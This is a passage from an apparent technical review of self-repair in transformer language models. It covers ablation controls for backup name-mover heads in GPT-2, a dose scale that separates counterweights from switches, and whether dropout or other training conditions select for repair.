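An ablation can do more damage than a random one without removing anything specific to the task. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ablated each head in GPT-2 small during a word-copying task, chose the five with the largest effects, and tested them on new examples. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. The five heads also affected copying more than arithmetic, but about 8% of random sets showed at least as large a difference, and in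 a larger rerun about 27% did. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports a similar problem with whole circuits in five models. Ablating a task's circuit did more harm than ablating a random set of the same size, but the circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP layers.

Huang also found a mistake that would invalidate any test of this kind. An attention layer mixes its heads' outputs before adding them to the residual stream, so setting a slice of the layer's final output to zero removes a mixture of all the heads. The effects measured this way barely correlated (0.057) with those of correct ablations, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

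To test specificity, Gong and colleagues kept the list of documented backups fixed and changed which heads they removed. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the task, displacement of the output, and depth in the network. They then scored the remaining heads on new prompts. When they removed the true name movers, the scores distinguished the backups from other heads with an AUC of about 0.94. The AUC averaged about 0.40 for the 16 matched sets, which means the backups tended to rank slightly below other heads.

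One weakness of the matching is that it equates the damage left after compensation. The name movers contribute 2.52 logits, and the network restores most of the loss. A random set that lowers the right name's lead by the same 0.28 may have disturbed the network much less before compensation. Two other comparisons help because they involve far more damage. Removing a group of induction heads that feed the circuit lowered the lead by 1.34, nearly five times as much as removing the name movers did, but the AUC was only 0.36. Removing the heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name lowered the lead by 1.31 and gave an AUC of 0.69. That intermediate score makes sense because those heads influence what the name movers write.

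The result also weakened when Gong and colleagues removed unrelated heads along with the name movers. The AUC was 0.92 with one unrelated head and 0.74 with four. A general disturbance can't easily explain this pattern. The wrong sets of heads may also have backups, but different ones.

### Holding the backups still

Heads can respond to the loss of other heads without making up for it. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, had Llama-3.1-8B find a sentence buried in a long text. At each step of the model's answer, they disabled some of the heads attending most strongly to the word it was about to copy from that sentence. Other heads then began attending to the word, including several that often attend to words being copied. Accuracy still fell from 1.0 to 0.0 as the number of disabled heads rose to 20.

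A freezing test checks whether a response contributes to the recovery. It holds the backups at their outputs from the intact network, so they still contribute what they normally would but can't add more. When Gong and colleagues froze the eight documented backups, the right name's logit fell by 0.57. That is about half of the 1.11 logits those heads had added, perhaps because other heads could still respond.

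They ran the same test on other sets of eight heads.

| How the frozen heads were chosen | Documented backups among them, on average | Further fall in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Documented backups | 8 | 0.57 |
| Highest growth scores | 4 | 0.90 |
| Largest effects in the damaged network | 1 | 0.03 |
| At random | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Strongest correlation with the name movers | 3 | 1.97 |
| Highest gradient-based importance in the intact network | 0 | 1.36 |

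The random sets varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.37, so 0.57 is not exceptional. Freezing some sets with few or no documented backups caused a much larger loss, possibly because heads that normally oppose the right name then keep opposing it at full strength. The test can therefore show that a group's response matters to the output, but the size of the loss doesn't identify the group as a backup.

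### Redundant paths

Two parts can also cover for each other without either responding to anything. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) connects this to the distinction between overdetermination and preemption in the study of causation. In overdetermination, both causes operate and either alone would have been enough. In preemption, one cause produces the effect, but a second would have produced it if the first had been absent. The paper classifies backup heads as a case of preemption.

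Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe how paths combine as logic gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and in an ADDER gate each input contributes separately. Removing one path into an OR gate changes little, so a search that removes paths one at a time can miss it. They therefore added the reverse test, which runs the model on an altered text and restores one normal value at a time, so that either path into an OR gate can restore the effect alone. In the indirect-object circuit, the OR gates they found almost always joined heads with the same function.

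The backup in Gong and colleagues' proof is one input to an OR gate. Its activity is 1 whether or not the primary component is present, but it gets a high growth score because that activity begins to affect the output when the primary component is removed. Freezing a component at its normal output distinguishes this case from a real response. Freezing doesn't make the answer worse if the component is merely redundant, but it does if the component needs to increase its output. The backup name movers do increase their output, and freezing them makes the answer worse, so redundancy alone doesn't account for their behaviour as a group.

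It may account for some of them individually. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each backup head affected the right name's lead before and after ablating the name movers. Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 had about the same effect both times, which makes them independent contributors, like the inputs to an ADDER gate. The effect of head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from lowering the lead by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. Conditional co-ablation could miss a reversal like that because it compares only the sizes of effects, not their direction.

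Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, argue that redundancy is part of a network's normal operation rather than something ablation triggers. They searched GPT-2 for a small subset of connections that could complete the indirect-object sentences on its own, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two subsets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. With all other connections set to zero, each subset produced the right name every time.

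But a path that works in isolation may not take over when another fails. When they removed the first subset and kept the rest of the network, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between the two names, even though 93% of the second subset remained. This is not a typical ablation, because the search had favoured subsets whose removal does a lot of damage. Still, it shows why finding a second path is weaker evidence of backup than observing what the network does after losing the first.

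### Specific responses without a repair function

The matched controls and the freezing test support the claim that the backups, as a group, respond specifically to the loss of name movers and that their response restores part of the right name's lead. This is the weakest claim someone could mean by saying that a head repairs the output on purpose.

The negative name movers also respond specifically. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that head 10.7 lowered the right name's lead by 1.25 in the intact network but raised it by 0.27 after they ablated the name movers. Copy suppression can explain at least the reduced opposition without any repair function. We would therefore expect a specific response that improves the output both from a head that training selected for repair and from a head with another job that depends on the missing part.

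When one of a town's two bakeries closes, the other sells more bread, but it doesn't when the shoe shop closes. If the second bakery couldn't bake more, people would go without bread. But its owner may have opened it just to sell bread, not to provide a backup.

### Other circuits and models

The evidence for specific repair is much weaker outside the name-mover circuit. Gong and colleagues removed four different groups of heads from GPT-2 small, testing each group on three kinds of prompt. After each removal, they froze each remaining head in turn to measure how much it contributed to the recovery, then compared these contributions with growth scores from separate prompts. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 tests but averaged only 0.123, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The average was about 0.2 for the name movers and the induction heads, 0.07 for the heads that steer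 the name movers, and 0.03 for heads that detect repeated words. Growth scores therefore poorly predict which individual heads contribute to the repair.

They also tested eight other models with between 160 million and 8 billion parameters. In each, they removed the four strongest induction heads together with the ten remaining heads with the highest growth scores. This did between 1.9 and 22.5 times as much damage as removing the same four heads with ten random ones. In three of the eight models, however, removing the next ten induction heads instead did more damage. The test measures total damage, so a head that was important all along counts as much as a backup. The results are therefore compatible with Rushing and Nanda's impression that nothing repairs induction heads.

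*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies circuits that represent whether something is animate. After removing each circuit, the researchers ran the same search on the remaining connections and found no strong, compact backup. They note that the search could have missed a backup spread over many more connections.

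## Testing whether the response switches on or was there all along

A head that responds specifically to the loss of another head may do little until that head fails and then take over, as the word "backup" suggests. Or it may always contribute less when the other head contributes more, in which case its response to ablation follows a rule that already applies in the intact network. Telling these apart requires knowing how the head responds between the intact state and complete removal of the other head.

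### What deletion leaves out

The toy model that McGrath and colleagues used to contrast replacement with erasure shows the problem. An early component x copies the input u, a later component f responds, and the output is x + f. For replacement, they make f a switch that gives 0 if x = u and u otherwise. The response could instead be f = u − x, which supplies whatever x lacks.

| Early component | Switch | f = u − x | Erasure, f = −x |
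|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, x = u | 0 | 0 | −u |
| At half strength, x = u/2 | u | u/2 | −u/2 |
| Deleted, x = 0 | u | u | 0 |

Comparing the intact network with a deletion covers only the top and bottom rows, where the switch and the proportional response, u − x, are identical. They differ at half strength. The proportional response brings the output back to exactly u, while the switch overshoots to 1.5u because it adds a full u when only half of u is missing.

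Deleting the component on many different inputs doesn't distinguish a switch from a proportional response. Compensation at layer 23 of the Chinchilla model is nearly linear, but each point is a complete ablation on a different prompt. The switch in the toy model would also produce a straight line, because it supplies 1 when u is 1 and 3 when u is 3.

Gong and colleagues came closer to a clean test when they removed one, two and then three name mover heads and saw the response grow gradually. But each step still removed a whole head, and several backups with different thresholds could produce the same gradual rise. A clean test has to weaken the same component gradually on the same input.

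### Putting every ablation on one scale

Ahmad and colleagues ran such a test on models judging whether a statement is true. They took facts from an existing collection and paired each one with a false version that has the same subject and wording but a different answer of the same kind. The model reads a statement and answers "True" or "False". Its verdict margin is the average logit of the words for the right verdict minus the average for the wrong one. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs.

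In each model, one or two core neurons, the primary components in this experiment, account for much of the verdict. When Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to the values they take on the opposite statement, the margin fell by 53–57%.

Let a be a core neuron's activation on the statement the model is reading, and a′ its activation on the paired statement. The midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast is D = a′ − a. Setting the neuron to a value v then gives

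dose = 2(m − v)/D.

If v is the neuron's own value a, the dose is +1 and nothing has changed. If v is a′, the dose is −1 and the signal is fully inverted. If v is halfway between a and a′, the dose is 0 and the neuron carries no information about which of the two statements the model was given.

Ordinary ablations also have a dose on this scale, often far from 0. Suppose, for example, that a neuron's activation is 1 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, so m is 2. For the true statement D is 2, and setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of 2 × (2 − 0)/2 = +2. Low activation indicates truth for this neuron, and zero is even lower than 1, so the ablation strengthens the signal it was meant to remove. For the false statement D is −2, and the same ablation gives a dose of −2, which is twice as far from 0 as full inversion.

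Mean ablation gives an average dose of 0 if the reference set contains equal numbers of true and false statements. But the dose can be large for pairs with a small contrast, and its absolute value reached 5.1 in these data. Under resample ablation, the dose depends on the replacement. For a true statement, a replacement from another true statement keeps the dose near +1, so little changes, while one from a false statement brings it near −1. Ahmad and colleagues infer that some of the scatter between replacements comes from later components responding to different doses, not from noise.

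This could explain part of the irregularity Rushing and Nanda found when they ablated single heads. But they took their replacements from unrelated text, and a dose is defined only for a matching pair of inputs.

### Measuring a later neuron in the altered network

After setting the dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured what each later component contributes with the core neurons at that dose. Within the altered network, they replaced the later component's activation with its value on the paired statement. If the verdict margin falls, the component was supporting the right verdict, and if it rises, the component was opposing it.

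The replacement value has to come from a network altered in the same way, because a value from an unaltered network would carry the signal of an intact core back into the altered one. So when the model processes the paired statement, its core neurons get the same dose, measured from that statement's own starting point.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the margin is 2.0 with the core at dose 0 and that replacing a later neuron's activation lowers it to 1.7. The neuron then contributes 0.3 at that dose. Ahmad and colleagues repeated the measurement at doses of +1, +½, 0, −½ and −1, and then at −3, −5 and −7.

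The result is a total effect, whereas most earlier studies of self-repair measured direct effects, which are less reliable for components far from the output. Ahmad and colleagues think this is why those studies found compensating components only in late layers.

### Counterweights and relays

For doses between +1 and −1, the contribution E of a later component roughly follows a straight line:

E = own + g × dose.

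Here "own" is what the component contributes at dose 0, and g is the change in its contribution per unit of dose. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative g a counterweight, because it contributes less to the right verdict the more the core contributes. A component with a positive g is a relay, which passes the core's signal on.

The table compares an invented counterweight (own = −0.2, g = −0.4) with an invented switch that changes just before the dose reaches 0.

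| Dose | Counterweight | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| +½ | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| −½ | 0 | −0.2 |
| −1 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

Removing the core's signal raises both contributions by 0.4, so an ablation study would show the same compensation for each. But the counterweight follows the same rule before and after the removal, so its contribution depended on the core's signal all along.

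The experiment covered 81 components that come after the core neurons. Most were single neurons, and the rest were parts of attention heads. Slopes were reliably different from zero in 68 components, 52 of which were counterweights. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to the contributions at doses +1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at +½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation at those new doses, depending on the model. The models' pretrained versions showed the same kind of response, so instruction tuning didn't create it.

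The steepest counterweight in Qwen has a slope of −1.16. According to its line, it contributes −2.95 in the intact model and −1.79, its own contribution, when the core carries no signal. In an ablation study, that change of 1.16 would count as compensation, although the neuron still pushes against the right verdict. This is typical of the 53 components for which Ahmad and colleagues could locate the dose at which the contribution changes sign. For 32 of them, that dose lies beyond full inversion. Much of what looks like replacement in this task is reduced opposition, as it was in the late MLP layers of the Chinchilla model.

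The weights give some independent evidence that the coupling is part of the network rather than an artifact of the experiment. Ahmad and colleagues compared the vector that a core neuron writes to the residual stream with the weights that each later component uses to read from it. The more closely the two were aligned, the steeper the component's slope tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 across the four models.

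That support is limited because alignment tracked the size of a component's effect in the intact model about as well, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.86. Effect size and slope are hard to separate because the contribution at dose +1 is own + g, which already contains the slope. When the slopes were refitted without the intact run, they still correlated with alignment at between 0.43 and 0.83. Alignment also doesn't give the sign of a slope, so it can't distinguish a component that will compensate from one that will make the loss worse.

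### How far to trust the straight line

The response is smooth but not exactly straight. A curve through the same three doses predicted the responses at the half doses much better than the line did, with a squared error (relative to the measurement uncertainty) of 1,188, compared with 7,501 for the line. The curvature is small, and allowing for it barely changes the slopes. Beyond full inversion, most of the responses level off, and only ten of the 68 components continue to follow their lines. The law therefore holds only over the range between a core neuron's natural values on the two statements.

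A more serious problem is that the fits use averages over hundreds of pairs. If a neuron switched on at a different dose for each pair, and those doses were spread evenly, its average response would be a straight line even though its response for every pair was a jump. Plotting the response for single pairs would show whether this happens.

The doses also never go above +1. If the coupling is always present, a counterweight should oppose the verdict even more when the experimenter strengthens the core's signal, whereas a component that responds only to a failure should do nothing. Adding a dose of +1.5 would be easy and would test this difference directly.

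In models with two core neurons, the effect of changing both doesn't always equal the sum of the effects of changing each one. If the couplings were independent and fixed, the effects should add exactly. At full inversion in Mistral, changing both neurons moved the counterweights by more than the sum of the separate movements. In Gemma, changing both moved them by slightly less than the sum on average, 0.43 compared with 0.47. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the excess to the signal that one core neuron still carries when they alter only the other. A threshold that a single change doesn't reach could also produce an excess.

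The main results come from measurements at one token in one task. Ahmad and colleagues chose which components to test by looking for outputs that promote or suppress words such as "true", "fake" and "wrong". The counts of 52 counterweights and 16 relays therefore don't estimate how common each kind is in a language model.

### The name movers on the dose scale

To see whether the pattern extends beyond their own task, Ahmad and colleagues tested the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. They paired sentences with the two names swapped and varied the dose of name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Ten other heads in the known circuit come late enough to receive their output. The responses of seven of these heads changed linearly with the dose, and all seven were counterweights.

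Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had the steepest slope, −0.89, followed by head 11.2 at −0.13. Of the seven heads that Ahmad and colleagues class as backups, five had small but reliable negative slopes and two were flat. The tenth head, 11.10, had a curved response. The name movers affect it largely through head 10.7, and when Ahmad and colleagues set the doses of both 10.7 and the name movers, the response of 11.10 became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled.

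Ten heads are a small sample, and the fits depend heavily on the intact run. Without that run, two of the heads no longer have reliable slopes, and a head too early in the network to receive the signal appears to have one.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues provide separate evidence from the same circuit by measuring how much a head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. When they inserted the normal output of head 9.9 into a run on a sentence with no clue to the answer, the right name's lead rose by 2.58 logits. When they removed that output from a normal run, the lead fell by only 0.29. The difference of about 2.28 is the interaction between the head and the rest of the network. They also moved the outputs of six heads gradually from their normal values to their altered ones, and each interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. A switch that all prompts triggered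 at the same point would have produced a jump, but these results are also averages, so they don't rule out switches that different prompts trigger at different points.

The two studies' results also largely agree for individual backups. Heads 10.2 and 11.2, whose effects changed most when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers, have the steepest slopes of any backup on the dose scale. Heads 10.1 and 10.10, whose effects hardly changed, have slopes close to zero.

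### Release and recruitment

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the "passive release of a pre-existing coupling". Gong and colleagues say that ablation activates dormant backups in the same circuit. "Dormant" can mean that a component has no effect on the output while the primary component works, or that it does not respond to small changes in the primary component. A component can be dormant in only one of these senses, so the two conclusions may be compatible.

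In the network from Gong and colleagues' proof, for example, the backup contributes (1 − q) × w, where w is the amount at stake and q is 1 with the primary component present and 0 without it. The proof uses only those two values, but q could also be 0.9, and the backup would then contribute 0.1w. So a backup that is completely dormant when the primary component is intact still responds in proportion to the damage from the start. If q is treated as the dose, the backup's own contribution is w and its slope is −w, and the two cancel when q is 1.

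A neuron in layer 24 of Mistral comes close to this. Its own contribution is 0.095 and its slope is −0.093, so its line gives a contribution of 0.002 in the intact model and 0.095 at dose 0. Conditional co-ablation would probably identify it as a dormant backup, while the dose experiment identifies it as a counterweight, and both descriptions would be right.

As a group, the backup name movers already add to the correct name's lead in the intact network, so they are not fully dormant. If their contribution always falls as the name movers' output rises, it would increase when the name movers are removed, without any mechanism switching on.

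The accounts conflict only over components that don't change when the primary component is slightly weakened but respond once the damage passes some threshold. Ahmad and colleagues call such a response "genuine gating" and accept that their results don't rule it out. A coupling that was there all along better explains the heads and neurons they measured. The attention layer in the Chinchilla model that contributed far more after an earlier layer was ablated remains a good candidate for a switch, because no one appears to have varied the strength of that ablation.

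### Why a straight line doesn't rule out repair

A component that follows a fixed rule could still be there to repair something, although the paper's subtitle, "Counterweights and the Semblance of Self-Repair", could be read as suggesting otherwise. Neither McGrath and colleagues nor Ahmad and colleagues make this argument, but it needs only the toy model.

A straight-line response rules out a switch, but it doesn't rule out error-correcting control. For example, the response f = u − x is linear and always active, and it follows the same rule before and after damage. It supplies the difference between a target u and the actual signal x, so the repair is perfect: x + (u − x) = u whatever happens to x. Engineers call this proportional control. The thermostatic valve on a radiator works in roughly this way, letting through more hot water the colder the room is, and its makers designed it to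 regulate the temperature.

The slope can't distinguish a controller's response, u − x, from an erasing response, −x, because both have a slope of −1. Holding x fixed and changing the right answer, u, can distinguish them, because this alters only the controller's output.

The results at dose 0 are a version of this test. There, the core neuron has the same value for both statements, so a later component's own contribution must come from other information about which statement is true. On the dose scale, the core's signal is dose × u. A controller aiming at the right verdict would supply (1 − dose) × u, so its own contribution would be positive and equal in size to its slope.

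The Mistral neuron fits that prediction, but among 52 counterweights a near match could easily arise by chance. Nearly two thirds of the counterweights, including the steepest in each model, have a negative contribution of their own, which means they push against the right verdict even when the core carries no signal. They look more like components that damp any strong verdict, much as head 10.7 damps copied words, than ones that steer the model towards the truth.

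Damping can be a kind of control if the target is a level of confidence. Suppose the rest of the network supplies 3 units of support for a verdict and the controller's target is 2. The controller will then subtract support even when the core supplies none. A controller like this should respond to any change in total support, whether or not the change comes through the core.

Ahmad and colleagues came close to testing this when they trained a perturbation that acts on attention and MLP layers throughout the network. Fifteen of the components that began to support the verdict in the dose experiment also did so under this perturbation, and under the two interventions combined. Control predicts this result, but the perturbation may also have changed the core neurons, and if it did, a fixed coupling to the core predicts the same result. Repeating the experiment with the core neurons held at their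 intact values would distinguish the two explanations.

The shape of a response is even weaker evidence about what training selected a component to do. Any smooth function is nearly straight over a short enough range, so a component could produce a linear response whether training shaped it for repair or for another job. A response that switches on would not be evidence of a repair function either, since a neuron can stay inactive until its input passes a threshold for reasons unrelated to damage.

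A coupling that is always active weakens the argument that training can't select a backup for a primary component that never fails. The primary component's signal varies on ordinary text, and the coupling affects the output whenever it does. Gradient descent can therefore shape the coupling even when nothing is damaged, although the benefit may be better-calibrated confidence, unrelated to replacing a missing part.

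## Finding out whether training selected for repair

Experiments on the finished weights can't directly show whether training selected any of these couplings for repair, because networks with the same weights respond the same way to every ablation, however they were trained.

An investigator therefore needs evidence about training. Some developers release checkpoints, copies of a model's weights saved during training, which show when a part acquired its behaviour. Changing the training conditions is more informative, because a part that exists for repair should weaken or disappear if there is nothing to repair during training.

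### How failures reward a backup

A simplified model shows what training would need in order to build a backup. Suppose that a primary head fails on a fraction p of the training examples. The average loss is

(1 − p) × (loss when the head works) + p × (loss when the head fails).

A fully dormant backup has no effect while the primary head works, so it can only lower the loss on the failures. Let b be the backup's strength, and suppose that each unit of strength lowers that loss by g. Suppose also that weight decay, the routine shrinking of weights, adds a cost of cb²/2. The part of the average loss that depends on the backup is then

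−pgb + cb²/2,

which is lowest when b = pg/c. The strength of the backup is proportional to how often the primary head fails. If failures become a hundred times rarer, the backup becomes a hundred times weaker, and if they never happen, training leaves no backup at all.

Explanations in which training selected for self-repair differ mainly in what causes the failures being repaired: deliberate damage, accidents of training, or texts that the primary head handles badly.

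### The dropout hypothesis

Dropout is the obvious source of failures during training, and Wang and colleagues suggested that it had left GPT-2 small "optimized for robustness to dysfunctional parts". *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) reports that GPT-2's developers used a dropout rate of 0.1.

OpenAI's first GPT model applied dropout to attention weights, among other places. If GPT-2 did the same at a rate of 0.1, each name mover head would have lost its connection to the right name in about one training sentence in ten. All three would have lost it together in about one in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). Training would then have produced some failures much like the ones Wang and colleagues created by removing all three heads, even though dropout's losses are scattered.

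McGrath and colleagues wrote that they had disproved this hypothesis. DeepMind had trained their 7-billion-parameter model without dropout, stochastic depth or layer dropout, the last two of which skip whole layers, and the model still compensated for ablated layers. *Copy Suppression* notes that the Pythia models were also trained without dropout. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in these models when they ablated single heads on ordinary text. Gupta and colleagues found it on the indirect-object task, where Pythia-410M restored everything they removed.

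These results refute the claim that self-repair requires dropout, but dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2. Without dropout, the backup name movers might have restored half as much as they do now, or might never have formed, leaving only the recovery that comes from reduced suppression. The Chinchilla-style model can't rule this out, because it differs from GPT-2 in size, training data and much else.

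Comparing GPT-2 with Pythia doesn't show whether dropout encourages copy suppression either. *Copy Suppression* reports weaker copy suppression in Pythia, as one would expect if dropout encouraged it. But GPT-2 also uses the same matrix to encode and predict tokens, while Pythia uses separate ones, which could explain the difference equally well.

### Natural dropout

After rejecting dropout, McGrath and colleagues looked for another benefit that could explain the Hydra effect. They drew on a framework from the biologist Niko Tinbergen, whose *On Aims and Methods of Ethology* (1963) distinguished four questions about an animal's behaviour: what causes it, how it develops during the animal's life, how it helps the animal survive, and how it evolved. A full answer to one can leave the others open. The questions don't carry over perfectly to neural networks, since training is the counterpart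 of both development and evolution, but they help separate a benefit during training from a benefit in the finished model.

"The Hydra Effect" conjectures that self-repair might help only during training. If gradient descent occasionally broke a component, the break would act as a "natural dropout", and a network that could tolerate the loss would do better.

The conjecture needs an explanation of how an accident leads to a lasting backup. Each step of gradient descent reduces the loss only on the current batch of text, so it can't prepare for a future failure. But it can respond to a failure that has already happened by strengthening whichever heads can supply the missing answer. If the original head then recovers, those heads may remain as backups, though weight decay would gradually weaken them unless failures recurred or the heads had some other use.

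Components sometimes stop performing a function during training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked the heads of Pythia-160M over 300 billion tokens of text. Head 4.6 began moving names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, the model's main successor head, which predicts the next item in a series such as the days of the week, lost that ability while another head gained it. Performance on the tasks remained stable. Tigges and colleagues thought self-repair might have contributed, but they didn't test this.

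These changes could be the accidents that natural dropout requires, but the order of events matters. If head 4.6 failed first, other heads may have compensated at once and then grown stronger. If other heads had already learned to move names, there would have been less pressure to keep head 4.6, and it would have declined as a result. An investigator could test this by ablating head 4.6 at the last checkpoint where it still moved names and checking whether the heads that later replaced it immediately contributed more. If they didn't, the later stability came from ordinary learning through changes in the weights.

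McGrath and colleagues also mention superposition as a rival explanation but don't explain how it would cause self-repair. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. This might cause later components to respond to signals from unrelated features. *Superposition and Dropout*, a forum post about small models, reports that dropout reduces superposition, even compared with a dropout-free model trained only to the same level of performance. If superposition causes self-repair, adding dropout could weaken self-repair, which is the opposite of what Wang and colleagues' hypothesis predicts.

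### Why negative heads form

Another approach is to look for a benefit that doesn't depend on failures. *Copy Suppression* proposes three theories of why training produces negative heads such as head 10.7, and a way to test each on checkpoints.

| Theory | Why suppression would lower the loss | What to look for while the head is forming |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Extra certainty gains little when a prediction is right and costs a lot when it is wrong | The head helps most where the model is extremely sure of a wrong token |
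| Naive copying | A word that has appeared is more likely to appear again, so early heads learn to copy too readily | Negative heads form at about the time that other heads start copying |
| Shared matrix | A model that encodes and predicts tokens with one matrix tends to predict the current token again | The head attends from each token to itself |

All three theories have some support. Head 10.7 reduces the model's overconfidence, whereas most heads increase it. Examples such as "All's fair in love and love" suggest that copying needs to be limited. The strongest negative heads reported in the paper were in models with a shared matrix, but a shared matrix can't explain the weaker ones in Pythia.

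As evidence on naive copying, Dahiya and Blondin report that Pythia models go through a stage early in training when they prefer the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. In Pythia-160M this preference is strongest at step 2,000, when the model favors the right name in only 31.7% of sentences. At that step, the head that later suppresses the repeated name gives less than 1% of its attention to that name's second mention. By step 3,000 that share has risen to 85%, and the model has begun to recover.

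Transplanting the mature head's weights into the model at its worst point raised the right name's lead from −0.753 to +0.849, 35% of the way to its final value. The same experiment covered 68% of the distance in Pythia-410M and 41% in Pythia-1B. Suppression would therefore have helped these models as soon as it appeared, even if no head had failed, and that benefit is enough to explain why training would build such a head.

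The order of events is weaker evidence than the transplant. A repair mechanism would also have to form after the thing it repairs, so the fact that copying came first fits either account. Dahiya and Blondin don't know whether suppression could only develop after copying or whether the training data happened to make copying develop first. They suggest changing the data, or interfering with copying during training, to see whether suppression still develops.

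Their study also bears on natural dropout. The model's loss on general text kept falling throughout this stage, so one behaviour can become worse than chance during gradient descent while the model as a whole improves. The same dip occurred in all nine additional training runs they examined. Training therefore exposes a network to internal errors, at least for a while, although these errors come from a head doing the wrong thing rather than one that has stopped working.

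### When compensation appears

None of these checkpoint studies ablated a primary head at successive stages of training to measure how much the other heads compensated, and apparently no other study has. The experiment would be straightforward with Pythia, which has 154 public checkpoints per model. An investigator would identify the name movers at each checkpoint, ablate them, and record how later heads respond with the normalisation scale frozen.

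If the later heads are just additional name movers, they should be able to compensate from roughly the time they learn to copy names. If training selected them to cover for failures, that ability should grow mainly while the name movers are unreliable. The later heads may instead be former name movers that kept some of their old ability after other heads displaced them. Such vestiges should fade as training continues, whereas backups that still lower the loss should persist.

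Ahmad and colleagues offer a coarser comparison. They found the same response before and after instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. Relative to the damage done, the response in Gemma, Qwen and Mistral was larger before tuning. In Mistral, the compensating components restored 24–25% of the lost verdict margin in the original model and 8–11% in the tuned one. This narrows down when the couplings arose, but doesn't show whether they arose because they repair damage.

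### Networks trained under damage

When engineers damage a network during training, tolerating that damage lowers the training loss, so training selects for it. Such networks can serve as positive controls, cases in which the right answer is known in advance. If a test for selected repair detects nothing in them, it is probably not sensitive enough.

Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019), in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, trained transformers with LayerDrop, a method that skips randomly chosen layers. Removing layers from the finished networks, without retraining, reduced performance much less than it did in networks trained normally. *Scheduled DropHead*, by Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2020), randomly drops whole attention heads during training, partly to prevent a few heads from dominating. Dropping whole heads is the closest match to the damage that researchers do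 when they study self-repair.

Good performance after damage doesn't show how a network achieves it. Suppose two networks each give the right answer a lead of 3.0 logits, and each still has a lead of 2.4 after an experimenter removes its strongest head.

| | Contribution of the removed head | Contribution of the other heads, before and after | Fall in the lead | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
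| Spread-out computation | 0.6 | 2.4, then 2.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Active compensation | 3.0 | 0, then 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

Training with random damage rewards both solutions, and the first may be easier to learn. The LayerDrop results show that such training produces tolerance to damage, but they don't show which solution the networks learned.

Fewer studies compare networks damaged during training with networks trained normally. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted single layers from image classifiers whose layers add to a running sum, as a transformer's do. Training with stochastic depth, which skips layers at random, made the classifiers only slightly more tolerant of deletion, because normally trained ones could already lose most single layers with little harm. Much of the tolerance in networks of this kind evidently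 comes from the architecture and ordinary training.

In the most relevant comparison in language models, Liu and colleagues trained versions of Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and BERT (a model that fills in missing words) with and without dropout. The versions without dropout predicted text better. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training was also worse than using none.

Liu and colleagues also tried to change facts stored in the BERT models. One editing method worked slightly more often in the model trained without dropout, while another worked equally well in both. They suggest that dropout leads a network to store several independent copies of a fact, so an editing method has more to change. This would be spread-out computation, with every copy active all the time. The evidence for these copies is weak, because the first method succeeded more than 99% of the time in both models. They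 didn't ablate components to see whether others responded.

### The same dispute in biology

Biologists have a similar disagreement about genetic robustness, the ability of organisms to develop normally despite mutations. *Evolution and Detection of Genetic Robustness* (de Visser, Hermisson and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes three explanations. The adaptive explanation is that natural selection favoured robustness because it protects against mutations. The intrinsic explanation is that robustness is a consequence of how the trait works. The congruent explanation is that selection favoured protection against environmental changes, such as heat, and the same mechanisms happen to protect against mutations.

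All three have counterparts in neural networks. Backups that training selected to compensate for internal failures would be adaptive. Recovery that follows from normalisation, or from adding many layers' outputs, would be intrinsic. If later layers learned to correct poor predictions on difficult sentences, and therefore also correct the effects of an ablation, their robustness would be congruent. The adaptive account faces the same difficulty in both fields, because protection against a rare failure brings little benefit and so is only weakly selected for.

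In *A Test of Fisher's Theory of Dominance*, Orr (1991) separated the adaptive explanation for recessive mutations from the intrinsic one. Many organisms carry two copies of each gene, and one normal copy is usually enough to keep them healthy. R. A. Fisher proposed that selection gradually built up this protection. Orr looked at *Chlamydomonas*, an alga that spends most of its life with only one copy of each gene, so selection has had almost no opportunity to favour protection by a second. When researchers produced algae with two copies, most mutations were still recessive.

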